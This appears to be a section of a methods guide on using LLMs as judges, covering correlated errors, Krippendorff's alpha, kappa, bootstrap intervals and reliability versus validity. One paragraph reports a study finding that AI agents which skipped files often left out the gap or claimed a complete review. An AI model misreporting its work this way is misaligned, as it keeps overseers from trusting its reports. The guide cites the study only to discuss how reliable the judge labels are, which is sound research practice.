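The first sum runs over the judges and the second over the pairs of judges. Jⱼ is 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if it votes no. The number hⱼ describes judge j's own tendency to vote yes, and Wⱼₖ is the coupling between judges j and k. A positive coupling makes the two judges more likely to vote yes together. If every coupling is zero, the judges are conditionally independent.

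The simpler version uses the same couplings whether the correct label is yes or no. It still produces a weighted vote, but the weights account for overlap between judges. The fuller version has separate couplings for the two labels, so agreement can itself be evidence. In an extreme case, each judge votes yes on half the items whichever label is correct, but the judges nearly all vote the same way when the correct label is yes and split when it is no. No single vote is informative, but a lopsided result in either direction means the correct label is probably yes.

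Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the methods with ten judges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, at temperature 0. The relevance task, whether a passage contains an answer to a question, is close to a coverage label. The summary task, whether a news summary is factually correct, is close to a faithfulness label. The third task was to recognise toxic comments. The methods learned from the votes alone, and the researchers used the reference labels only to measure accuracy:

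| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
| Ising model, same couplings for both labels | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Ising model, separate couplings | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

The better Ising model beat the weighted vote by 7 to 10 points on each task. But these models need a lot of data. Ten judges form 45 pairs, so the fuller version must estimate 90 couplings, and the researchers used between 1,000 and 3,000 items per task. It would be hard to estimate that many couplings reliably from a benchmark of 100 answers.

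On all three tasks, the strongest coupling was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which come from the same company. Models from different companies also had positive couplings on average, so choosing one judge from each company reduces coupling but doesn't remove it.

### How many independent judges a panel contains

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this overlap for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, much like a faithfulness label with three options. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people. By the error-correlation formula for repeated votes, the nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges.

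The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method and weighting the judges by their accuracy. These closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Both methods handle shared errors poorly, so this result doesn't rule out larger gains from an Ising model. It is still a reason to compare a panel with its best member as well as with a simple majority, because the best member may be just as accurate and cost far less.

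Stronger judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two answers 92% of the time on average. They come from three companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A larger panel of six strong and five weaker models was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority vote wasn't consistently more accurate. On the same questions it was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the smaller panel, while on a second dataset it was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0%.

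Model names are a poor guide to which judges will agree. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), four OpenAI models looked for the first mistake in each of 57 runs of a coding agent. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer for 52 runs, while the next most similar pair, GPT-5.5 and o3, agreed on only 21. The paper describes the four judges as two lineages rather than four independent opinions. The GPT-6 judges usually pointed to an early step and found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs, while the older models pointed to later steps and more often found no mistake. But GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model tested separately, agreed with GPT-5.5 more often than with GPT-6.1 Sol.

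The close agreement between the GPT-6 judges didn't mean they were right. When the researchers restarted the agent just before and just after the steps each of these judges had marked, its chance of success hadn't fallen at 30 of 46 steps. Choosing one step out of dozens is harder than giving a yes-or-no label, so the exact rates don't carry over to correctness or coverage, but the risk of counting near-duplicates as separate votes still applies.

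This risk also affects panels that use an extra judge to settle disagreements. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 label each case, and GPT-6 Astra decides whenever they differ. If the two GPT-6 models are as similar on this task as they were at finding mistakes, GPT-6 Astra will often agree with GPT-6.1 Sol. An adjudicator from another family would avoid this, but cases in which all three judges make the same mistake still wouldn't reach it.

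No voting rule that Hossain and colleagues tested was best for every pattern of shared errors, so they recommend using a small set of trusted labels to choose one. They trained a program to make this choice and gave it 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight datasets on factual accuracy. It selected a simple majority every time.

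## Computing pairwise agreement and Krippendorff's alpha

Whether the votes come from five runs of GPT-4o or from five different judges, researchers usually summarise how well they agree with one or two numbers. The simplest is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of votes on the same item that match. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement within items to the disagreement that would result from shuffling the votes across items, so two sets of votes can have the same pairwise agreement but very different alphas.

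### Counting matching pairs

If an item has k votes and y of them are yes, its pairwise agreement is

[y(y − 1) + (k − y)(k − y − 1)] / [k(k − 1)]

The numerator counts matching pairs of votes and the denominator counts all pairs, with each pair counted twice in both. Five identical votes give 100%. A split of four to one gives (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4), or 60%, because four of the ten pairs include the odd vote and so don't match. A split of three to two gives 40%.

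Consider two sets of 100 items with five votes each:

| Votes on an item | Items in set A | Items in set B | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 yes, 0 no | 45 | 90 | 100% |
| 4 yes, 1 no | 5 | 10 | 60% |
| 1 yes, 4 no | 5 | 0 | 60% |
| 0 yes, 5 no | 45 | 0 | 100% |

Each set has 90 items at 100% and ten at 60%, so the average is 96% in both.

"Agreement" can also refer to other numbers. In both sets, all five votes match on 90% of the items, and 98% of the votes match the majority label of their item. If a paper reports only "agreement between runs", the figure could therefore be 90%, 96% or 98% for the same votes.

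### Alpha for yes-or-no votes

Alpha is one minus the ratio of two disagreements:

alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

The observed disagreement, Dₒ, is one minus the pairwise agreement. The expected disagreement, Dₑ, is the chance that two votes drawn at random from the whole set differ, whichever items they belong to. With n₁ yes votes, n₀ no votes and n votes in total, it is

Dₑ = 2n₁n₀ / [n(n − 1)]

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example in which Meg and Owen each label ten items with 0 or 1. They agree on six, so the observed disagreement Dₒ is 0.4. Their 20 labels include 14 zeros and 6 ones, so the expected disagreement Dₑ is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4 / 0.442, or 0.095. It is this low because shuffled labels would match 56% of the time, close to the observed 60%.

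The same calculation for the two sets of judge votes gives:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes | 250 | 490 |
| No votes | 250 | 10 |
| Observed disagreement | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Expected disagreement | 2 × 250 × 250 / (500 × 499) = 0.501 | 2 × 490 × 10 / (500 × 499) = 0.039 |
| Alpha | 0.92 | −0.02 |

In set A, shuffling the votes would make half of all pairs disagree, compared with 4% in the actual votes, so the votes clearly depend on the item. In set B, 98% of the votes are yes, so pairs would nearly always match even after shuffling. Alpha is slightly negative for set B because the ten no votes are on ten different items. Shuffling would occasionally put two of them on the same item, which would create slightly fewer mismatched pairs.

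With so few "no" votes, alpha depends almost entirely on how they are spread across items. If the ten "no" votes in set B came from all five runs labeling the same two items "no", alpha would be 1, but pairwise agreement would rise only from 96% to 100%.

Alpha can therefore be near zero even when the judge rarely changes its label. According to Krippendorff, this happens when observers can't tell the items apart or assign labels as if drawing them at random from a common pool. A judge that ignored the items and said yes 98% of the time would produce about nine items with a single no vote in every hundred, which is almost exactly the pattern in set B. But an accurate judge could produce the same votes if all 100 items deserved a yes and it made an occasional mistake.

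### When every vote is the same

If all 500 votes are yes, the observed and expected disagreements are both zero, so alpha is 1 − 0/0, which is undefined. This can easily happen with coverage labels, such as when GPT-4o labels every sampled sub-question as covered. The votes are perfectly repeatable, but they provide no evidence that GPT-4o would ever label a sub-question as not covered.

Changing one of the 500 votes to no makes alpha exactly 0, although pairwise agreement is still 99.6%. If all five votes on one item change to no instead, alpha is 1. A researcher who has only a handful of no votes should show them individually rather than rely on a coefficient.

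Software can return a value for alpha even when all scores are identical. RCampus' *IRR Krippendorff's Alpha Data Quality Warnings*, a help page for a tool that teachers use to score students, warns that the tool does this and that the value doesn't reflect meaningful reliability. Reporting "undefined, all votes yes" is safer than recording a 0 or a 1.

Alpha can handle unreadable votes because it allows a different number of votes per item. Krippendorff weights each item by its number of votes and drops any item with only one, since a single vote can't form a pair. An item with two yes votes, two no votes and one unreadable reply counts as a 2–2 split. A report of alpha should include the number of unreadable votes, since they tend to cluster on certain items.

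### Alpha and the spread of yes-probabilities

Suppose one judge votes repeatedly on an item, the votes are independent, and each is yes with probability p. Two votes differ if the first is yes and the second no, or the other way round, so they differ with probability 2p(1 − p).

Next, average this over all items. Let m be the mean yes-probability and V the variance of the yes-probabilities. The average of p² is m² + V, so the observed disagreement is approximately

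Dₒ ≈ 2(m − m² − V) = 2[m(1 − m) − V]

Shuffling breaks the link between votes and items. Two shuffled votes are both drawn at the mean rate m, and they differ with probability

Dₑ ≈ 2m(1 − m)

Putting these into the formula for alpha gives

alpha ≈ 1 − [m(1 − m) − V] / [m(1 − m)] = V / [m(1 − m)]

The article on the R package *krippendorffsalpha* defines a version of alpha as one minus a ratio of average squared distances. It also links this version to the analysis of variance, the standard method for separating variation between groups from variation within them. Here, the groups are items, so alpha is the share of the total variation in votes that comes from differences between items. The rest comes from the judge's votes varying on the same item.

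The formula for alpha has the same form as the error correlation used to predict the benefit of majority voting, but uses "yes" votes instead of correct ones. Alpha therefore needs no human labels, but it can't show whether the votes are correct.

If every yes-probability is 0 or 1, V equals m(1 − m) and alpha is 1. This is why runs at temperature 0 usually have a higher alpha than runs at temperature 1. If all items have the same yes-probability, V is 0 and so is alpha, whether that probability is 50% or 98%.

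Because V and m depend on the items, so does alpha. Suppose a judge says yes with probability 0.95 to clearly good answers and 0.05 to clearly bad ones. It is equally consistent on both kinds, and only the mix changes:

| Good answers | Bad answers | Pairwise agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 |
| 98% | 2% | 90.5% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0% | 90.5% | 0 |

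A judge's alpha can therefore fall because the models it judges have improved, so fewer of their answers are wrong. For this reason, comparing alphas between two benchmarks, or between an old model's answers and a new model's, can be misleading. To compare two judges, a researcher should have them label the same items.

The formula needs the true yes-probabilities. Replacing them with the observed shares of yes votes makes alpha too high, because shares based on five votes vary by chance even if the yes-probabilities don't. For set B, this shortcut would give 0.18 instead of −0.02. The calculation from pairs doesn't have this problem.

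More runs don't systematically raise alpha either, because it measures the consistency of single votes. They only make the estimate more precise. This helps when comparing a study with three runs to one with ten, but alpha therefore understates how repeatable a majority label is on items where the judge clearly favors one label.

### What kappa and AC1 treat as chance

Papers on LLM judges also report Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and, less often, Gwet's AC1. All three have the same structure:

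(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Alpha fits this structure too, since agreement is one minus disagreement. The four statistics differ in what they expect from chance. In the table, a and b are the yes-rates of two raters, and m is the yes-rate over all votes:

| Statistic | What it treats as chance | Expected agreement | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters vote independently, each at their own yes-rate | ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0.92 | −0.02 |
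| Fleiss' kappa | All votes come at random from one pooled yes-rate | m² + (1 − m)² | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | The actual votes land on items at random | 1 − 2n₁n₀ / [n(n − 1)] | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Raters guess at random on some items | 2m(1 − m) | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are nearly the same for binary votes. If every item has the same number of votes, alpha equals kappa + (1 − kappa) / n, where n is the total number of votes. For these 500 votes, the difference is at most 0.002. A much larger gap suggests that the researchers used different data or a different distance between labels, or made a calculation error.

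Cohen's kappa compares only two raters, so researchers with more than two usually average it over all pairs. The values in the table assume that the minority votes are spread evenly over the runs. If one run had cast all ten no votes in set B, kappa would be 0 for the four pairs with this run and undefined for the other six. Alpha would stay at −0.02 because it treats the runs as interchangeable, so the yes-rate of each run is worth checking separately. If one run's rate differs a lot from the others, the model or the settings may have changed.

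Separate yes-rates matter more when the raters are different judges. Suppose two judges disagree on 40 of 100 answers. If each judge alone says yes on 20 of these, and both say yes to half of all the answers, Cohen's kappa is 0.20. If the first judge says yes and the second says no on all 40, with yes-rates of 70% and 30%, kappa rises to 0.31. Alpha is 0.20 in both cases. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object to kappa partly because they argue that a consistent difference between raters is evidence of unreliability and shouldn't raise the coefficient.

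For AC1, the statistician Kilem Gwet instead assumed that raters guess only on some items, and that two guesses on a yes-or-no question match half the time. AC1 estimates the share of guesses as 4m(1 − m), which is 100% if yes and no are equally common and close to zero if nearly all votes are the same. The expected agreement is half of this share. In set B, it is only 3.9%, so AC1 subtracts little and stays close to the pairwise agreement.

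This makes AC1 attractive for skewed labels, but a high AC1 doesn't show that the judge can distinguish between items. A judge that ignored the answers and output "yes" at random 98% of the time would also have an AC1 of about 0.96, but its alpha would be about zero.

Statisticians disagree about which behaviour is better. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a study in which 20 coefficients gave significantly different results on the same data. It also describes growing complaints since 2013 about paradoxes in Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, the two most popular coefficients. For repeated judge runs, specifying what to measure resolves much of the dispute. Pairwise agreement measures how often a rerun would give the same label, and alpha measures how much of the variation in labels comes from the items. Reporting both, with the number of yes and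 no votes, lets readers see why they differ.

### The thresholds of 0.667 and 0.8

In his textbook *Content Analysis*, Krippendorff describes an alpha of at least 0.800 as the customary requirement and 0.667 as the lowest limit for tentative conclusions. These thresholds are conventions, and a score that decides whether a student passes may need a higher minimum alpha than one used to choose between two prompts.

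Hayes and Krippendorff also say that the minimum acceptable alpha depends on the research problem. In their example, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles about a political candidate, and alpha was 0.76. They estimated a 95% chance that the true value was below 0.8, but only about a 1% chance that it was below 0.7. A study that required 0.8 would therefore be in "serious trouble" with these ratings, while one that required 0.7 would be fairly safe. They consider it irrelevant whether agreement is significantly better than chance, because trustworthy data need to meet a much higher standard.

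The thresholds are even less suitable as a pass mark for repeated runs. The judge in the earlier table has an alpha above 0.8 on a balanced set and below 0.667 when 90% of the answers are good, although it is equally consistent on each item. Krippendorff also intended the thresholds for independent people. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of text-analysis software, Krippendorff treats one coder's ability to repeat their own labels as weaker evidence than agreement between independent coders, and both as weaker than agreement with a trusted standard. An alpha of 0.9 between five runs of GPT-4o is therefore not equivalent to an alpha of 0.9 between five people.

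### A bootstrap interval over items

A different sample of items would give a different alpha, so the number needs an interval. The bootstrap estimates one by resampling the data:

1. Draw 100 items at random from the 100 in the study, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep the five votes on each item together.
2. Calculate alpha for this new set, including a new expected disagreement.
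3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.

For set A, this gives an interval of about 0.87 to 0.96. Most of the width comes from variation in the number of split items. The original set has 10, and the resampled sets usually have between 5 and 16.

Hayes and Krippendorff's software draws pairs of votes instead of items. For set A, drawing 1,000 pairs would give a narrower interval of about 0.90 to 0.94. A four-to-one split produces four mismatched pairs, and drawing them separately treats them as independent evidence. Drawing whole items is the better way to estimate how alpha might change with new items.

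Sometimes even items are too small a unit to resample. If a study checks ten sub-questions against each of 20 reports, one vague report could cause several split votes. Resampling whole reports, with all their sub-questions and votes, accounts for this.

The bootstrap works badly when one label is very rare. For set B, it gives an interval for alpha of about −0.03 to −0.01. Set B contains no item with five no votes, so the resampled sets can't contain one either. Replacing one unanimous yes with a unanimous no would raise alpha to 0.31, and replacing three would raise it to 0.58. Even with no unanimous no among the 100 items sampled, up to about 3% of all items could still be of this kind, so the interval is much too narrow.

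Alpha may also be undefined for some resampled sets. If only one of 100 items has a no vote, about 37% of the resampled sets will leave that item out and contain only yes votes. Software may silently drop these sets or assign them a default value. Researchers should report how many sets had an undefined alpha and, if there were many, collect more items with the rare label instead of quoting the interval.

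### An alpha of 0.999 beside a kappa of 0.439

Published alphas are worth checking against the other statistics in the same paper. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains medical chatbots using lists of criteria that a good reply should meet. To test their judges, Wang, Liu and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4.1, label whether the replies in 200 medical cases met each case's criteria. The roughly 14,500 votes are binary and resemble coverage labels.

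The paper reports an item-level alpha of 0.999 and a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.439 over pairs of judges. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the heavy imbalance between positive and negative labels. But as set B shows, imbalance lowers nominal alpha for a given pairwise agreement, because it raises the expected agreement. It affects Cohen's kappa in much the same way, so nominal alpha on these votes should be close to 0.44, or slightly lower if some judges were more lenient than others.

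An alpha of 0.999 would require almost perfect agreement. Six votes on each of about 2,400 criteria form roughly 36,000 pairs. Expected disagreement is at most about 50%, so even an alpha of 0.9985, which rounds to 0.999, allows no more than 27 mismatched pairs. One dissenting vote on a criterion creates five mismatched pairs, so at most five criteria could have had any disagreement. With so few disagreements, kappa could be as low as 0.439 only if almost every label were the same, but then alpha would be low too.

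Another comparison in the paper suggests that the labels weren't very skewed, at least in part of the data. A physician labelled 60 of the cases, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the physician on 79.6% of the labels (kappa 0.578), which implies an expected agreement of about 52%. If the judge and the physician had similar yes-rates, roughly 60% of the labels were of one kind and 40% of the other. Wang and colleagues chose these cases because the judges often disagreed on them, so the labels for the remaining cases could be more skewed.

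A different distance function can't explain the 0.999 either. Some versions of alpha count a large difference between labels as worse than a small one, but yes and no can differ by only one amount, which cancels out in the ratio. Nominal, ordinal and interval alpha are therefore equal for binary votes.

Calculating alpha from total scores for each case, instead of single labels, would probably not give a value close to 0.999. The paper reports an intraclass correlation for these scores, which measures how much of their variation comes from real differences between cases. This correlation is 0.553 for a single judge, and an interval alpha on the same scores should be similar. The correlation is higher for the average of all six judges, at 0.881, because averaging cancels out some of their differences.

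The most likely explanation is an error in the calculation or in how the votes were arranged for it, but confirming this would require the original votes. The kappa of 0.439 is the better guide to agreement on single criteria. For case scores from one judge, 0.553 is more relevant than 0.881, which Wang and colleagues prefer as their main measure of the panel, because 0.881 applies to an average over six judges.

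### An alpha of 0.78 beside a kappa of 0.60

Alpha and kappa can also differ for a harmless reason. *FactoryBench* (2026) tests whether language models understand sensor data from industrial robots. Three judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2) graded 6,617 free-text answers as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1). Fleiss' kappa was 0.60, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78.

With three votes on so many answers, nominal alpha would also be 0.60. But the paper states that it used interval alpha, which weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two grades. A disagreement between 0 and 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, and one between 0 and 1 has a weight of 1, whereas Fleiss' kappa weights both equally.

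This choice can change alpha a lot. The newspaper ratings in Hayes and Krippendorff had four levels, from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Alpha was 0.48 when any two different levels counted as equally far apart, and 0.76 when the calculation took their order into account, because most disagreements were between neighbouring levels.

The figures in *FactoryBench* fit the same explanation. All three judges agreed on 87.5% of the answers, exactly two agreed on 11.9%, and all three gave different grades on 0.6%. Pairwise agreement was therefore 91.5%. This figure, the kappa and the judges' average grades together imply that about 88% of the grades were 0, 7% were 0.5 and 5% were 1. If every disagreement had been between neighbouring grades, interval alpha would have been about 0.82. It drops to 0.78 if about 7% of the mismatched pairs were between 0 and 1, which is consistent with the paper's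 statement that such disagreements were very rare.

Both numbers are therefore plausible, but they measure different things. Interval alpha suits a benchmark that averages the grades, because a half-point disagreement then matters less than a full-point one. Fleiss' kappa measures how well the judges agreed on the exact grade. Neither measures agreement on a yes-or-no label made from these grades, for example by counting only a 1 as correct. That would require computing alpha again on the converted votes. Only about 5% of those votes would be positive, so the result would depend heavily on a few hundred answers.

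## What agreement between runs can and cannot show

High agreement between runs supports the prediction that the same judge would give nearly the same labels if it labelled the same items again with the same prompt, model version and settings.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examines what AI agents report after a review in which they skipped some of the files. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether each report admitted the gap, left it out or claimed a complete review. It labelled 774 reports eight times each and gave the same label all eight times for 91.1% of them. When the researchers drew one vote per report at random, no headline rate moved by more than one percentage point. The judge's variation therefore can't explain the paper's finding that agents often mislead. But on 43 of the 69 reports with split votes, the judge was divided between leaving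 the gap out and claiming a complete review, and repeated votes can't show where a person would draw that line.

Even small variation between runs matters when scores are close. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o-mini scored 200 items per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals are narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but they are about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

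### Stable labels can be wrong

Low agreement proves that some votes are wrong. If 20% of all pairs of yes-or-no votes on the same item differ, at least 10% of the votes must be wrong. High agreement doesn't prove that the votes are right, because two matching votes can both be wrong.

If a judge returns "yes" for every item, its runs agree perfectly. Alpha can reveal a judge that returns "yes" almost regardless of the item, as in the skewed example in the previous section, but it can't reveal one that consistently responds to the wrong feature. For example, a judge that accepted every long answer and rejected every short one would have an alpha of 1.

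Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured both properties on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one answer is objectively better. They ran 17 judges three to five times at temperature 0. The table shows five of them:

| Judge | Alpha between runs | Kappa with the correct labels | Verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|
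| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 0.289 | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 0.875 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 0.606 | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 0.325 | 38.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.891 | 0.487 | 18.1% |

Qwen 3 8B and Claude Opus 4.6 were almost equally stable, but Qwen's verdicts were far less accurate. On more than a third of the pairs, Qwen's choice depended on which answer came first. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.309, but it was not part of the repeated runs.

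Stability was somewhat predictive of accuracy. The rank correlation between alpha and kappa was about 0.37 across all 17 judges and about 0.62 without Qwen 3 8B. But you can't tell from alpha alone whether a judge is an exception like Qwen 3 8B.

Scores can also agree closely between runs but correlate weakly with human ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models each rated 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times per answer. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average ratings of nine people. LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average. The people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so disagreement among them is unlikely to explain the models' low correlations.

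In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a judge marked passages in AI-written stories and sorted them into categories. Its categories agreed at 0.875 between runs, but the passages it marked barely matched those that people had marked. For Hausa, the strict F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) was 0.08. Human disagreement is a more plausible explanation for some of the mismatch here, because the human annotators agreed with one another much less than the judge did with itself.

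### Removing the variation without removing the errors

If inconsistency caused most of a judge's errors, making the judge fully consistent should make it more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tested this in *Rating Roulette* with SummaC, a benchmark that requires one faithfulness label for each summary. The judge receives an article and a machine-written summary, and returns 0 if the summary is consistent with the article and 1 if it isn't. In one example, the article is about a white humpback whale seen off Australia, but the summary says someone captured the whale off the Western Isles, so the correct label is 1.

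Three openly available models labelled the test set three times at temperature 0.6: Llama-3.1-70B, a smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B. The researchers also ran each model with sampling switched off, so that it always chose the most likely token. They compared the labels with human ones using balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%:

| Judge | Alpha over three runs | Single run, mean and standard deviation | Majority of three | Sampling off |
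|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% ± 2.1 | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.63 | 69.8% ± 0.5 | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 79.4% ± 0.3 | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Switching sampling off removed the variation between runs but did not raise accuracy. All three judges scored 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than in their average sampled run, a drop of no more than one standard deviation between runs. It is therefore safer to say that accuracy hardly changed than to conclude, as Haldar and Hockenmaier do, that switching sampling off hurts performance. Without sampling, Llama would look perfectly reliable to anyone who checked only its agreement between runs, although its labels were not much better than guesses.

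The more stable judges here were also more accurate. This doesn't mean stability made them accurate, because the models differ in many other ways, and making each model fully stable didn't make it more accurate.

Majority voting beat the run without sampling by 1.4 to 3.0 points. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, one reason may be that a run without sampling follows only one line of reasoning.

### High agreement is a reason to stop voting

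The more the runs agree, the fewer labels extra votes can change. When three votes on an item split two to one, two of the three pairs of votes differ, while one of the three votes differs from the majority. The share of labels that change when a majority of three replaces a single run is therefore, on average, half the share of pairs that differ. If 4% of pairs differ, an average of 2% of labels change. Even an unlimited number of votes could change no more than 4%, because the chance that one vote differs from an item's long-run majority is never higher than the chance that two votes on that item differ.

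For example, if a judge's single votes are right 85% of the time and two votes on the same item agree 96% of the time, a majority of three can raise its accuracy to at most 87%. Unlimited votes can raise it to at most 89%, which leaves at least 11 of the original 15 errors in every 100 labels. The judge can reach these limits only if every changed label corrects an error.

Alpha sets a similar limit. With yes-or-no labels, expected disagreement is at most about 50%, so an alpha of 0.9 means that no more than about 5% of pairs differ. A majority of three can then change at most 2.5% of the labels. High alpha therefore means that most of the extra votes were unnecessary, not that repeated voting has worked.

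A researcher who finds such an alpha after two or three runs should stop there and start collecting human labels, which can reveal the errors that the judge repeats. Skipping three more runs over 1,000 items would save only about $17 at the GPT-4o prices quoted earlier, which wouldn't pay for many human labels. The greater benefit is more time to work on errors that voting can't correct.

Low alpha doesn't guarantee that voting will help. In the SummaC test, Llama had an alpha of 0.33, and a majority vote over three runs could change up to 17% of its labels, but voting raised its balanced accuracy by only 2.3 points. If voting changed close to 17% of the labels, many of those changes must have replaced a right label with a wrong one.

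### New prompts and new model versions

Repeated runs keep the prompt and the model fixed, so their agreement can't show what would happen if either changed. In Yagubyan's test, a new prompt changed the most common verdict in a quarter of cases. Five identical votes from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o don't show how the November version or GPT-6 Luna would label the item.

Researchers need correct labels to learn whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a more sophisticated reliability statistic doesn't remove this need. In a coverage task, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct labels were known. The statistic, KR-20, measures how consistently the points on a list distinguish better answers from worse ones. On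 the 180 answers with readable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's labels and 0.523 for the correct labels, so a perfect judge would have received almost the same value.

Comparing the judge's labels with the correct ones was far more informative. The judge accepted 10.4% of the absent points and rejected only 0.1% of the present ones, so it was clearly too lenient. Five of the 130 points accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so a researcher could start rewriting there.

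### Clearer rubrics and agreement with people

A judge can also consistently apply a rubric that measures the wrong thing. Under the SummaC prompt that Haldar and Hockenmaier used, missing key points count as inconsistencies. But a summary can leave out a key point without saying anything false, so a judge that follows this instruction may reject a faithful summary in every run.

Disagreement between judges can be a sign that a rubric is unclear, and it is tempting to rewrite the rubric until they agree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether this also brings judges closer to people. Their procedure had three steps:

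1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into smaller criteria.
2. Five judges applied these criteria to a development set. Three were Claude models, and the others were GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.
3. The editor rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, up to half of each rubric and never more than five. It added examples of clear passes and failures where the development set contained them.

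The editor never saw human labels. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other criteria, chosen at random, in the same way to check whether any similar edit would raise agreement.

Han and Kim used three datasets with human labels. SummEval contains 1-to-5 ratings of news summaries, and USR contains ratings of chatbot replies on several scales. HealthBench has yes-or-no labels for whether a medical reply meets a criterion, so it is the closest to coverage labelling. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance, though in their own version-control system rather than an external registry. They counted a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

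The table gives the differences between the targeted edits and each alternative, with 95% intervals. Agreement with people is a rank correlation for SummEval and USR, and macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for yes and no) for HealthBench.

| Dataset | Alpha between judges, compared with the original rubric | Alpha between judges, compared with random edits | Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric |
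|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, targeted edits to the disputed criteria raised agreement between the judges (alpha) from 0.577 to 0.646. Random edits had almost no effect, so the choice of criteria mattered. The judges' agreement with experts did not detectably change. On HealthBench, their agreement with physicians fell, but the fall was not statistically significant after correction for nine comparisons.

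The main result comes from only one of the three datasets, SummEval. On HealthBench and USR, alpha didn't rise by the required amount, so these datasets can't show whether a large rise would have brought the judges closer to people. The edited HealthBench criteria also applied to only 120 of the 799 test items. On SummEval, the interval includes a small improvement in agreement with experts. The study shows that agreement between judges can rise without a detectable gain in validity, but it doesn't show that this always happens.

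Suppose two judges disagree about whether "about a week" covers the required point "seven days". Either a rule that accepts equivalent wording or one that demands the exact number would settle the dispute, but the judges' votes don't show which rule the human raters had in mind. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a few human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

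The SummEval edits also changed how often each judge's repeated scores differed, lowering the share from 10.2% to 5.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite but raising it from 8.6% to 11.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Agreement between judges can therefore improve while one of them becomes less stable.

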